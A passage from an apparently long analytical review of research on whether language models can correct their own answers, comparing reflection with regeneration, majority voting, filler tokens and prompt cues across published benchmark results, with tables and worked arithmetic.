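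There are also reasons to discount some of these gains. Asking the models to think step by step, without any review, added 5.5 points on GSM8K, about as much as the best review methods. Step-by-step prompting doesn't explain the gains on MATH, where it lowered the average score by 2.5 points. The GPQA gains are the largest in the table and the hardest to trust. GPQA questions normally have four options, so blind guessing should score about 25%. First-pass accuracy was only 18.6%, which suggests that many first answers were incomplete or unreadable, or that the models had to answer without seeing the options. If many first answers were unusable, the second pass may have gained many points just by producing usable ones.

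Tie and colleagues also measured recovery and harm rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with CoVe, and concluded that the method corrects errors with few misjudgments. The break-even formula gives a less favourable picture:

| Test | First-pass accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Implied change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
| AQUA (algebra problems) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
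| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

Claude's recovery rate was several times its harm rate on all three tests, but on two of them its initial accuracy was almost exactly at the break-even point, where re-checking leaves accuracy unchanged. The implied changes in accuracy are approximate because the answers Claude revised seem to have come from several models.

Reflexion without tools lost 10.1 points on MATH in the main results but beat the plain first answer by 4.3 points in a separate comparison of costs on 150 MATH questions. The two comparisons used different samples and perhaps different models, but a reversal that large makes it hard to rely on any single figure in the benchmark.

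### Finding an error and fixing it

Correcting a mistake without help seems to require noticing that something is wrong, finding the faulty step and producing a better answer. Yin Li measured these abilities separately, using the wrong answers that three models had given to the harder GSM8K problems. One prompt asked the model whether its solution was correct. Another asked it to verify the solution and correct any errors. A third supplied the step that the model itself had identified as the first mistake.

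| Model | Wrong answers | Detected the error | Fixed it without a hint | Fixed it with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

The weaker models' higher recovery rates didn't always depend on detecting errors. Claude 3 Haiku fixed nearly three times as many errors as it detected, so it can't have been relying on the judgment that the detection prompt measured. It probably just solved the problem again and sometimes got a different result. GPT-3.5, by contrast, labeled most of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only about a quarter of them.

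GPT-3.5's detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%. Without knowing how often GPT-3.5 rejected its own correct solutions, we can't tell whether it recognized errors or tended to reject solutions regardless of whether they were correct.

DeepSeek fixed eight errors with a hint and five without, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of 30, so the data don't support Li's conclusion that hints hurt all three models. Hints clearly hurt the other two, and a likely reason is that their hints often pointed to the wrong step. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models could correct errors once someone told them where the errors were. Together, the two results suggest that finding an error is usually harder than fixing it.

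Allowing up to three rounds of reflection raised the share of errors fixed to 67.9% for GPT-3.5 and 60.8% for Claude, but only to 20.0% for DeepSeek. These figures overstate the benefit of reflection, because every problem began with a wrong answer and each round gave the model another chance to correct it. They do support Li's view that DeepSeek's few remaining errors were harder to fix.

Models may also be worse at finding errors in text they wrote themselves. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a paper on reviewing work in a fresh session, describes an experiment by Tsui in which 14 open-weight models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from someone else. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

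### Writing trick questions and revising them

The tests described so far have one right answer per question. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task, writing new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known item from the test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Each new item needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a published item.

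Each model completed eight sessions of four items. In half the sessions it had to invent the items, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions that were not in the published test. Three language models judged the results, and an item failed if any of them objected. The tested model then explained why its items had failed, wrote itself some advice, and tried again.

The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. This isn't intrinsic self-correction, because the software retried only the failed items. A fairer comparison is with what a plain second attempt would achieve:

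| Task | First attempt | Expected if retries succeed as often as first attempts | Actual result after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent new items | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Find existing items | 29% | 49% | 60% |

The gain on invented items was no larger than expected from a second attempt alone, but the gain on existing items was about 11 points larger than expected, perhaps because the model now had information about which questions to avoid. The expected figures are only a rough guide, since the failed items probably came disproportionately from sessions where the model was already doing badly.

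When a retry failed, it failed for the same kind of reason as before in 85% of cases. Because a few kinds of failure were so common, randomly reshuffling the failures would have produced a match about 75% of the time. Only the excess of roughly 11 percentage points is evidence that models repeated their mistakes. In one session, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads spreading across a pond, reasoning that it was widely known but not part of the published test. The riddle is one of the test's standard items. On its second attempt, o4-mini gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again.

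The automatic judges agreed only moderately with human graders, so the pass rates are approximate. Even so, the lily pad case clearly shows a model mentioning a rule in its review and then breaking it.

### The strongest evidence in favour

Stav and colleagues report the most favourable results for intrinsic self-correction. They chose tasks where they thought re-checking might help. The table compares accuracy before and after re-checking, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

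| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 34.6 → 65.0* | 75.6 → 93.6* | 78.6 → 92.7* | 60.7 → 82.9* | 97.0 → 100* |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7* | 28.8 → 31.9* | 35.3 → 47.0* | 38.2 → 43.4* | 80.9 → 82.3* |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8* | 42.0 → 47.8* | 84.0 → 85.1 |
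| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0* | 16.5 → 23.5* | 34.2 → 35.4 |

In this literature, re-checking helps most clearly on the logic puzzles, known as Boolean satisfiability problems. All five models improved, and re-checking eliminated between 46% and 100% of their errors. Even Mistral Large, which had the highest rate of new errors, corrected its answers on 32.5% of the puzzles and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on only 2.1%.

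Accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BBEH rose for two models, fell slightly for two and barely changed for Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro had little room to improve, but the other four all started at 42% or lower and only two of them gained, so low first-pass accuracy isn't enough for revision to help.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and Stav and colleagues used its multiple-choice items. Gemini Pro's gain of 1.2 points there corresponds to 17 answers corrected and 15 spoiled, out of what appear to be 161 scored questions. A difference of two answers is no evidence of improvement. (This column combines two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the experiments, so the results for this exam come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

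The weaker models' results on this exam look even less like careful checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 22 of 200 questions right at first and kept only five of those answers after its review. It also corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Its final answer was therefore right 23% of the time when the first answer was right and 12% of the time when it was wrong. If the review had reliably identified right answers, the 23% should have been far higher. The model seems to have answered most of the questions from scratch, and its score rose slightly, from 22 to 27, because it had so few right answers to lose.

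Three word games tested a different use of review, in which the model considers alternatives to a move that may already be acceptable. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner pick out certain words and avoid others. When the model reviewed its clues before giving them, Claude Haiku's average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, and it replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time. Stav and colleagues describe this as over-revision, and Claude seems to have treated the request for a review as a request for a new clue.

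But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Frequent changes don't lower the score if the new clues are at least as good as the old ones. Claude's problem was that it kept hardly any of its good clues and its replacements were, on average, worse.

It is unclear how much of the improvement across these tests comes from reviewing the first answer. For the open BBEH questions, the first prompt tells the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and to give the exact string or number requested. The later prompts ask it to examine the reasoning and write a new solution. Stav and colleagues checked that the review prompts contained no extra information about the questions, but these prompts still encouraged the model to write out its working more than the first prompt did. With the same encouragement, the first pass might have achieved some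 of the gain.

The study also has no regeneration control, in which the model answers again without seeing its first answer, and no comparison with majority voting over several answers. Stav and colleagues list voting among the methods they left for future work. Their results are good evidence that the whole procedure raises scores on some tasks, but they don't show whether reflection helps more than a second attempt that uses the same amount of compute.

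### Why checking can be easier than finding

Here is a very small satisfiability problem, with three clauses that must all hold:

- a or b
- not a, or c
- not b, or not c

Suppose a model's draft sets all three variables to true. The first two clauses hold, but the third fails because b and c are both true. Changing b to false satisfies the third clause without breaking the others. The check shows that the draft is wrong, which clause fails and roughly what to change.

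Finding a solution becomes much harder as the puzzle grows. A puzzle with 30 variables has more than a billion possible assignments (2³⁰), and no known method is fast on every large formula. But checking one assignment against 100 clauses of three parts each takes at most 300 look-ups. A model that can't reliably find a solution in one pass may still be able to check one.

When an answer is easy to check, the recovery rate in the break-even formula rises because the model can see which clause failed and what to repair. The harm rate also falls, since a draft that passes every clause must be correct and the model has good reason to keep it.

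Answers to other kinds of questions are harder to check. To check an arithmetic word problem, a model usually has to work through it again, and if it misread the problem the first time, it may well misread it the same way. A model that doesn't know the fact an expert question requires still won't know it on review, so it can only keep its first guess or make another. Re-checking should therefore help most on puzzles with explicit rules, less on arithmetic, and least on questions of knowledge or taste.

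Stav and colleagues tested a version of this prediction on 23 kinds of BBEH task. They had two language models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each kind, then compared the ratings with the average gain from review. The rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Review raised scores by 7.9 points on sorting words, which the models rated easy to verify, and lowered them by 4.3 points on recommending films, which they rated very hard to verify.

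Ease of checking is far from a perfect predictor of the gain. A bracket-matching task was rated easiest to check but gained only 3.1 points. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and owns what. These puzzles were rated below average for ease of checking. The gain also correlated with how much reasoning a task requires (0.54), and zebra puzzles were rated as requiring the most. For Mistral Large and Gemini 3 Pro taken alone, the correlation with ease of checking was weak. Tasks that are easier to check probably do tend to gain more, but this tendency can't reliably predict the result for a particular model and task.

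An easy check also can help only if the model carries it out. The models that wrote trick questions had a simple rule to apply, comparing each item with the published ones. They still copied published items, although Weatherhead and colleagues note that these models can list such items when asked. In the logic puzzles, by contrast, the review prompt told the models to go through the clauses one at a time.

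This fits the main conclusion of the 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues. *Cross-Context Review* summarises the survey as finding no convincing success for self-correction with prompted feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Satisfiability puzzles are such a task, but an ordinary program can check their answers instantly and without error, so a developer who needed correct solutions would have little reason to rely on the model's own review.

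### Why studies disagree

Differences in starting accuracy, task and method explain many of the conflicting results, and some studies retry only the wrong answers, so accuracy can't fall. The wording of the review request also affects the results. Zhang had 11 models review the same set of first answers on BoolQ under five instructions, which ranged from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, with the neutral version lowering it least. The more forceful requests to change the answer introduced more errors than they corrected.

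A less obvious cause is that scoring software sometimes can't read an answer. A model may run out of tokens before it states its conclusion, or copy a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. The software marks such an answer wrong. If the model then gives the same conclusion in a readable form on the second pass, the result looks exactly like a corrected mistake. Chen and colleagues separate the two effects:

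change in accuracy = change among answers readable both times + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

Only the first term can show that a model revised its answer for the better. Chen and colleagues compared prompts that often led to cut-off answers with repaired versions, using the same eight combinations of model and task. Many revisions were cut off under the original prompts, so the second pass seemed to do harm. It seemed to help under the repaired prompts because most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers. The first term was small with both sets of prompts.

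They then took the reasoning each model had already written and made the model finish it with a readable answer by allowing it to produce only option letters or digits. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent effect and the first term. Some of the remaining difference may be genuine reconsideration, since even a forced answer requires the model to generate something new.

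In a smaller trial with two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, review seemed to add as much as 27.5 points, but the first term was exactly zero in all five tests. This trial is weaker evidence because one model became unavailable partway through and most of the tests had too many unreadable answers to meet the study's standard. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did often change their readable answers, frequently for the worse.

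Even when the software can read every reply, the measured accuracy depends on the rule for which answer counts. Zhang asked OLMo-3.1-32B to review its GSM8K answers and reply KEEP or CHANGE. Its first-pass accuracy was 47.5%. Accuracy after review was 48.6% when the software kept the first answer unless the second reply clearly indicated a change, but 26.8% when it scored whatever answer it could extract from the second reply. The model's replies were identical in both cases, so the choice of rule alone turned a gain of about one point into a loss of more than 20.

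## Does the gain come from reflection or from a second attempt?

When a score rises after a self-reflection step, the model may have found an error in its draft. But it has also done more computation, read the question again and had another attempt, and any of these could explain the gain. Researchers who have tried to separate these factors have mostly found that extra computation and extra attempts explain more of the gain than the model's critique of its draft does, at least in mathematics. The clearest exceptions are tasks where a model can check an answer against explicit requirements, such as logic puzzles and short programs.

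A regeneration control, in which the model answers again without seeing its draft or a request to reflect, shows how much of a gain comes from a second attempt alone. If the model scores as high this way as it does with reflection, reviewing the draft added nothing to its score.

### What a plain redraw does

A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly keeps an expected score of 70% when it answers again from scratch. On 100 questions, about 21 answers change from right to wrong and about 21 from wrong to right.

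The changes in each direction balance even if some questions are harder than others. If the model has a chance p of getting a question right on each attempt, its chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − p)p, which equals its chance of going from right to wrong, p(1 − p). The mix of difficulty affects only how many answers flip. A model that always gets 40 of the questions right and has an even chance on the other 60 also averages 70%, but only about 15 of its answers flip in each direction.

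Gains and losses rarely cancel exactly in a single run. In the first example, the standard deviation of the net change is about 6.5 answers, so a plain redraw would produce a gain of seven points or more in about one run in six. On the much larger GSM8K test, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points.

Redrawing can therefore explain any number of wrong answers becoming right, and a lucky gain on a small test, but not a gain that persists over a large test or many runs. A persistent gain requires either second answers that are better than the first or a way to choose the better of the two.

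The model might do the choosing itself, by redrawing only the drafts it doubts. If every question has the same chance A of a right answer, the earlier formula for selective revision simplifies to:

change in accuracy = A(1 − A)(W − V)

Suppose a model's first drafts are right 70% of the time (A), and so are its redrawn answers. If it redraws 60% of its wrong drafts (W) and 10% of its right ones (V), its score rises by 10.5 points, although it never located a faulty step. The real gain would be smaller, because wrong drafts are mostly on hard questions, where another attempt is also likely to fail. Still, a model that can detect a wrong answer without finding the error may gain from a second attempt.

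### What three calls can buy

Instead of paying for a draft, a critique and a revision, a tester could use the three calls to collect independent answers and take the most common one, which is majority voting. If the model is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three answers are right is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

So voting adds 8.4 points without any critique. It can add more when the wrong answers differ from each other, because a single right answer can then win a three-way tie. In this idealised case, a reflection step that raised the score from 70% to 75% would be a worse use of three calls than voting.

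Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the gain from voting, because a model that misreads a question once will often misread it again. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly on 60 questions and a 40% chance on the other 40 also averages 70%. Voting raises its accuracy on the easier questions to 97.2% but lowers it on the harder ones to 35.2%, if the wrong answers agree. The overall score is 72.4%, a gain of only 2.4 points.

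Real models do repeat their mistakes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, had two small open models attempt each problem up to 24 times. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 47% of the wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On a programming test, about 78% of the failed programs produced exactly the same faulty output as an earlier failure. A model has many more chances to repeat itself in 24 attempts than in three. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, grouped solutions to the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest, by similarity of meaning. Increasing the number of samples from 2 to 32 raised the number of groups only from about 1.2 to 2.5.

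### Reflection against regeneration

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They gave five models a second pass under two conditions. In one, the model saw its first answer with a short explanation and could keep or change it. In the other, it answered again without seeing its first answer or the explanation. They ran each condition ten times and compared the averages.

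Their mathematics task, MalAlgoQA, has 709 items. Each item gave a selected answer, which might be wrong, and four lines of reasoning. The model had to pick the reasoning that led to that answer, but didn't have to solve the problem. Another task, TISER, has 250 questions about the order and timing of events. The table gives accuracy in percent, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the conditions.

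| Model | MalAlgoQA, regenerated | MalAlgoQA, after reflection | TISER, regenerated | TISER, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 73.8 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.7 | 76.2 | 49.4 | 49.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.9* | 53.0 | 54.8* |
| GPT-4o | 79.4 | 79.2 | 52.6 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 53.6 |

Eight of the ten differences are half a point or less. Claude's gain on TISER is statistically significant (p = 0.0018), although Tao and colleagues write that reflection never gave a significant improvement over regeneration. It would remain significant after a strict correction for their 15 comparisons. But the gain is small, four or five questions out of 250, and repeated runs on the same questions can't show whether it would hold on new ones. The same caution applies to Claude's two-point loss on MalAlgoQA.

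On a third task, the models had to guess a reviewer's score out of ten from the text of a film review. Reflection made all five models worse than regeneration did, raising their average squared error by 8% to 29%.

The wording of the second prompt limits what these results can show. It presented the draft as "another annotator's" work, asked the model to agree or disagree, and told it not to simply copy the explanation. The models weren't told they were reviewing their own answers. This might have improved their revisions, since models often correct other people's errors more readily than their own, but the invitation to disagree might have made the revisions worse.

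The prompt also asked for an explanation of only one or two sentences, so the models had little room for new reasoning, except for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The experiment is good evidence that seeing a short draft adds little to answering again, but weak evidence about a long, step-by-step critique.

Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models on MalAlgoQA, over five runs. After reflection, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, drops of about three and eight questions. They compared these scores only with the first pass and had no regeneration control, so the results don't show whether a plain second attempt would have had the same effect.

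### Did the models know which answers were wrong?

On MalAlgoQA, the five original models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models could detect their errors, but a redraw would produce the same pattern. A model that is right 75% of the time and answers from scratch will change 25% of its right answers and at least 75% of its wrong ones, a ratio of at least 3. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is at least 19. The five models' first-pass accuracy ran from 75% to 95%, so the reported ratios are about what one would expect from models that detected nothing. (This assumes that each model has the same chance on every question, which is a simplification.)

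In the next test, each model received oracle feedback on whether its first answer was right, so it did not have to detect its own errors. With four options, guessing at random among the other three would correct 33% of the errors.

| Model | Recovery rate with oracle feedback |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Blind guess among the other three options | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
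| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5% in this test, about the same as the 86.7% that blind guessing would have produced. DeepSeek-R1 did better than guessing, but it had only about 37 wrong answers to correct, so its advantage amounts to about three questions. Llama and Mistral did much worse than guessing, so they must often have kept the answer they had just been told was wrong or switched to another plausible wrong one.

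With oracle feedback, the models also kept at least 97% of their right answers, which accounted for much of the benefit for the weaker models. The test therefore provides little evidence that these models could correct a wrong choice even when told it was wrong. However, picking the reasoning behind a given answer is an unusual task, and a model that has misjudged four short explanations has little to break down and correct.

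### Does revision need new information?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with a general principle: without outside information, revision can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer. In information theory, uncertainty has a precise measure called entropy. Write H(Y | X) for the uncertainty that remains about the right answer Y when one knows the question X. The draft D comes from the question plus some random sampling, so adding it to what one knows changes nothing:

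H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X)

The equation is correct, but it doesn't show that revision is useless. In a mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, the question already fixes the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero before the model writes anything. A model that gets such a question wrong has enough information but has failed to work out what the question implies, and more computation may be all it needs.

If the principle ruled out gains from revision, it would also rule out gains that plainly exist. Step-by-step prompting can greatly improve a model's answers, even though writing out its working gives the model no outside information. Voting adds no outside information either. Stav and colleagues found large gains on satisfiability puzzles, where the draft gives the model something specific to check.

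The principle is more persuasive for film reviews. The text of a review doesn't settle whether its writer gave the film a 7 or an 8, so some uncertainty would remain however long the model thought. Even there, the principle explains only why accuracy has a ceiling, not why reflection made the guesses worse. Tao and colleagues attribute that decline to the models drifting towards their usual ratings.

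Their measurements can't show whether reflection or a second attempt produces the gain. On multiple-choice questions, their "information gain" is the change in the logarithm of how often the model is right, which they acknowledge is accuracy on a different scale. A value near zero on MalAlgoQA therefore confirms that accuracy hardly changed, but it isn't separate evidence about the cause.

### More computation and a second reading

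One way to isolate the effect of extra computation is to give the model additional text that contains no information. A language model computes at every token, including those in the prompt, so meaningless text before the answer allows more computation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tried this on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The models had to reply immediately with a number, without writing any working.

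Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right with the plain question. It got 51% right when the prompt also included any one of three additions: the numbers from 1 to 300, 300 words of dummy Latin, or the problem repeated five times. For this model, repeating the problem helped no more than meaningless filler.

The effect varies between models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Greenblatt found that repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler, especially for weaker models. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53% to 68% with repetition and fell to 32% with filler.

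Repeating the prompt can also help because a model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without knowing the question. A second copy of the prompt lets it process the options again after reading the question. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models instructed not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so these models seem to have benefited from the second reading itself.

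The advantage nearly disappeared when the models could think step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons, it often starts by restating the question anyway.

This may also explain an earlier failure to replicate. The original study of re-reading, a technique that repeats the task, reported average gains of 2.5 to 2.9 points. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested the technique with six models on 750 hand-checked questions and found a significant improvement only for the two Llama 3 models. The prompts allowed the models to write out their working before the final answer, and several probably did so without being asked.

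Self-reflection prompts, including those in Inspect's self_critique(), usually repeat the question, so the model reads it a second time. That second reading is a serious alternative explanation for a gain when the model first gave a short, immediate answer, but a much less likely one when it first wrote out its full working.

### Checking an answer the model did not write

If reflection works by finding errors in a draft, a model should need a draft of its own. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) tested a prompt that supplies an arbitrary answer instead. In the version for mathematics problems, the user guesses that the answer is 1, says this may be wrong, and asks the model to check the guess before solving the problem. The model does both in one call.

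Accuracy rose for every model they tested. The table compares this prompt with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

| Model | GSM8K, step by step | GSM8K, check a guess first | MATH-500, step by step | MATH-500, check a guess first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.6% | 74.5% | 47.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.9% | 95.8% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 88.6% | 45.6% | 52.6% |

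The models hadn't made any mistakes yet, so they can't have gained by finding their own. The guess didn't contain useful information either, since changing it from 1 to 2025 made little difference. Supplying the true answer, however, helped a great deal.

Wu and Yao think that testing a guess makes the model spell out conditions it might otherwise overlook. In the bat-and-ball question, a model that guesses $1 for the ball has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the pair $3. Writing down how the two prices relate makes the tempting answer of 10 cents less likely. This is plausible, but the prompt also led the models to write 20% to 50% more text, and no comparison run had them write the same amount of unrelated text. The warning that the guess may be wrong could also have made them more careful.

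Gains were smaller on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where a model often lacks the facts it needs. Llama 3.1 8B went from 27.1% to 30.3%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 94.9% and made about 30% fewer errors, but on a 198-question test that is only about four fewer errors.

Checking a guess first also led to wrong answers on some problems that ordinary prompting got right, particularly with smaller models. In a problem about renovating a house, one model correctly rejected the guess of 1. It then took "increased the value by 150%" to mean that the new value was 150% of the old one, and calculated the wrong profit.

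A random guess at a program gives the model nothing worth checking, so for programming Wu and Yao used two calls. In the first, the model wrote a program. In the second, it received that program without the reasoning behind it, checked it and produced a final version. They compared this with two independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if either attempt passed the tests. No method of choosing between the two attempts could score higher than that.

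On HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% of the problems in one attempt and 84.8% in at least one of two independent attempts. When the model checked its first program and then wrote a second, the second program alone was correct 90.2% of the time. Ordinary self-correction, in which the model was also given its earlier reasoning, reached 85.9%. On MBPP, another programming test, the program written after checking was correct 61.5% of the time, slightly below the 62.6% for two independent attempts.

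The HumanEval result is among the better evidence that working from a draft can help more than making another independent attempt. Drawing a second independent answer, and always picking a correct one when either was correct, would have solved about nine fewer problems. But the test has only 164 problems, and the second prompt explicitly asked for a check before any rewriting, while the first did not. The experiment would be worth repeating with the same instructions in both conditions.

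### Comparisons at equal cost

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know whether reflection beats the same amount of ordinary sampling. Huang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind, although they tested debate, in which several copies of a model read and respond to each other's answers. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K with a single answer. With six responses, it scored 83.2% using debate and 85.3% using a vote without debate. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) similarly concludes that the gains from debate come mainly from the vote at the end.

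Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, applied the comparison to self-review and counted every token each method generated. He collected 16 independent answers to each question and calculated how accurate voting would be at different token budgets. He then compared each method with voting that used the same number of tokens. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and each answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

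In none of the 36 comparisons was a method reliably better than voting with the same amount of compute. In ten, the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two of the ten remained significant after a correction for making 36 comparisons. The overall direction is more convincing than any single result, because voting did better in all 18 comparisons that involved self-inspection. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than voting.

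One part of the experiment isolates judgement especially well by having each model write eight answers and then choose the best one. Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the eight. At 1.5 billion parameters, the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher than the model's choice on one test and 11.3 points higher on the other. At 7 billion, the advantage shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, which may be noise. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may well choose better than a vote does.

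Scores for standard Reflexion can also be misread. The model retries only if it labels its own answer as wrong, and the smallest model labeled every answer as correct, so it never reflected. It still compared well with voting because generating a single answer takes little compute.

Less careful comparisons point the same way but are weaker evidence. A typical one, *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026), reports that voting over six samples raised accuracy from 56.2% to 64.9%, while self-reflection raised it from 47.2% to 50.6%. The two methods started from baselines nine points apart and used different numbers of calls, so their gains aren't directly comparable.

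*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting did better than repeated revision on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME. Among the revision prompts, one that said only "Please re-answer" did better than one that asked the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. If that holds on larger tests, asking for a critique was at best unnecessary for those models.

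Bilal and colleagues report the main result in favour of reflection. They had models write eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 79.0% with plain voting to 81.6%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% to 58.0%. Both methods started with eight solutions, but plain voting took 8 model calls per question and the full procedure took 104, so a fair test would have needed a plain vote over many more samples.

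They also ran the procedure with the rounds of rewriting but without the critiques. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6%, so the critiques account for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points it gained over plain voting. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they account for 1.2 of 2.6 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B's large gain from rewriting may partly reflect a poor start. Wu and Yao measured 47.4% on the same test for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with a single step-by-step answer, well above the 29.4% from eight votes here. This suggests that many of the first solutions were unfinished or in the wrong format.

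## What changes when the prompt says to check for trick questions?

More computation and more attempts can raise a score without giving the model new information about the question. A prompt to check for trick questions does add information, because it hints that someone expects a trap. On a test made up entirely of trick questions, the hint is always correct, so it will usually help. On an ordinary question, it can lead a model to abandon a straightforward answer that was right. Many trick-question benchmarks contain no ordinary questions, so they can measure the hint's benefit but not the errors it causes on ordinary questions.

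### What the cue adds

A prompt that says to check for trick questions directs the model from the start to look for odd details, such as the well in the snail puzzle being no deeper than one day's climb. Without that cue, the model has to detect the oddity on its own.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows roughly how much a warning about trick questions can matter. Suppose a question contains a detail that looks slightly odd, and such details are ten times as common in trick questions as in ordinary ones. If only 2% of questions are tricks, the odds that this one is a trick are 10 × 2/98, or about 0.2 to 1. That is a probability of 17%, so ignoring the detail is reasonable. If the prompt suggests that half the questions are tricks, the same detail gives odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. Language models probably don't do this calculation, but they often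 behave as if a question that resembles a famous puzzle must be that puzzle, which is usually true in their training data.

A reliable cue also rules out an answer, because the obvious answer to a trick question is wrong by definition. Suppose a model gives the obvious answer a probability of 60%, the right answer 30%, and everything else 10%. If it learns for certain that the question is a trick, it can discard the obvious answer. The right answer's probability then rises to 75% (0.3 / 0.4), even though the model's reasoning about the problem hasn't improved.

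How much a warning about trick questions reveals depends on which questions it is added to. If a tester adds it only to trick questions, it identifies them, much as "Reflect on your incorrect solution" identifies a wrong answer. If the tester adds it to every question in a mixed set, it doesn't help the model tell which questions are tricks, and only makes the model more likely to treat any question as one. If a benchmark contains only trick questions, the warning reveals a small part of every answer, even if the tester didn't intend this.

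### Noticing a trap and solving the question

A model can fail a trick question because it misses the trap, or because it detects the trap but still can't work out the answer. A warning helps mainly with the first problem. If a model detects half of the traps and solves 90% of the questions whose traps it detects, it will get about 45% right. If a warning makes it detect every trap, its score doubles to 90%, although its ability to solve a question after detecting the trap hasn't changed.

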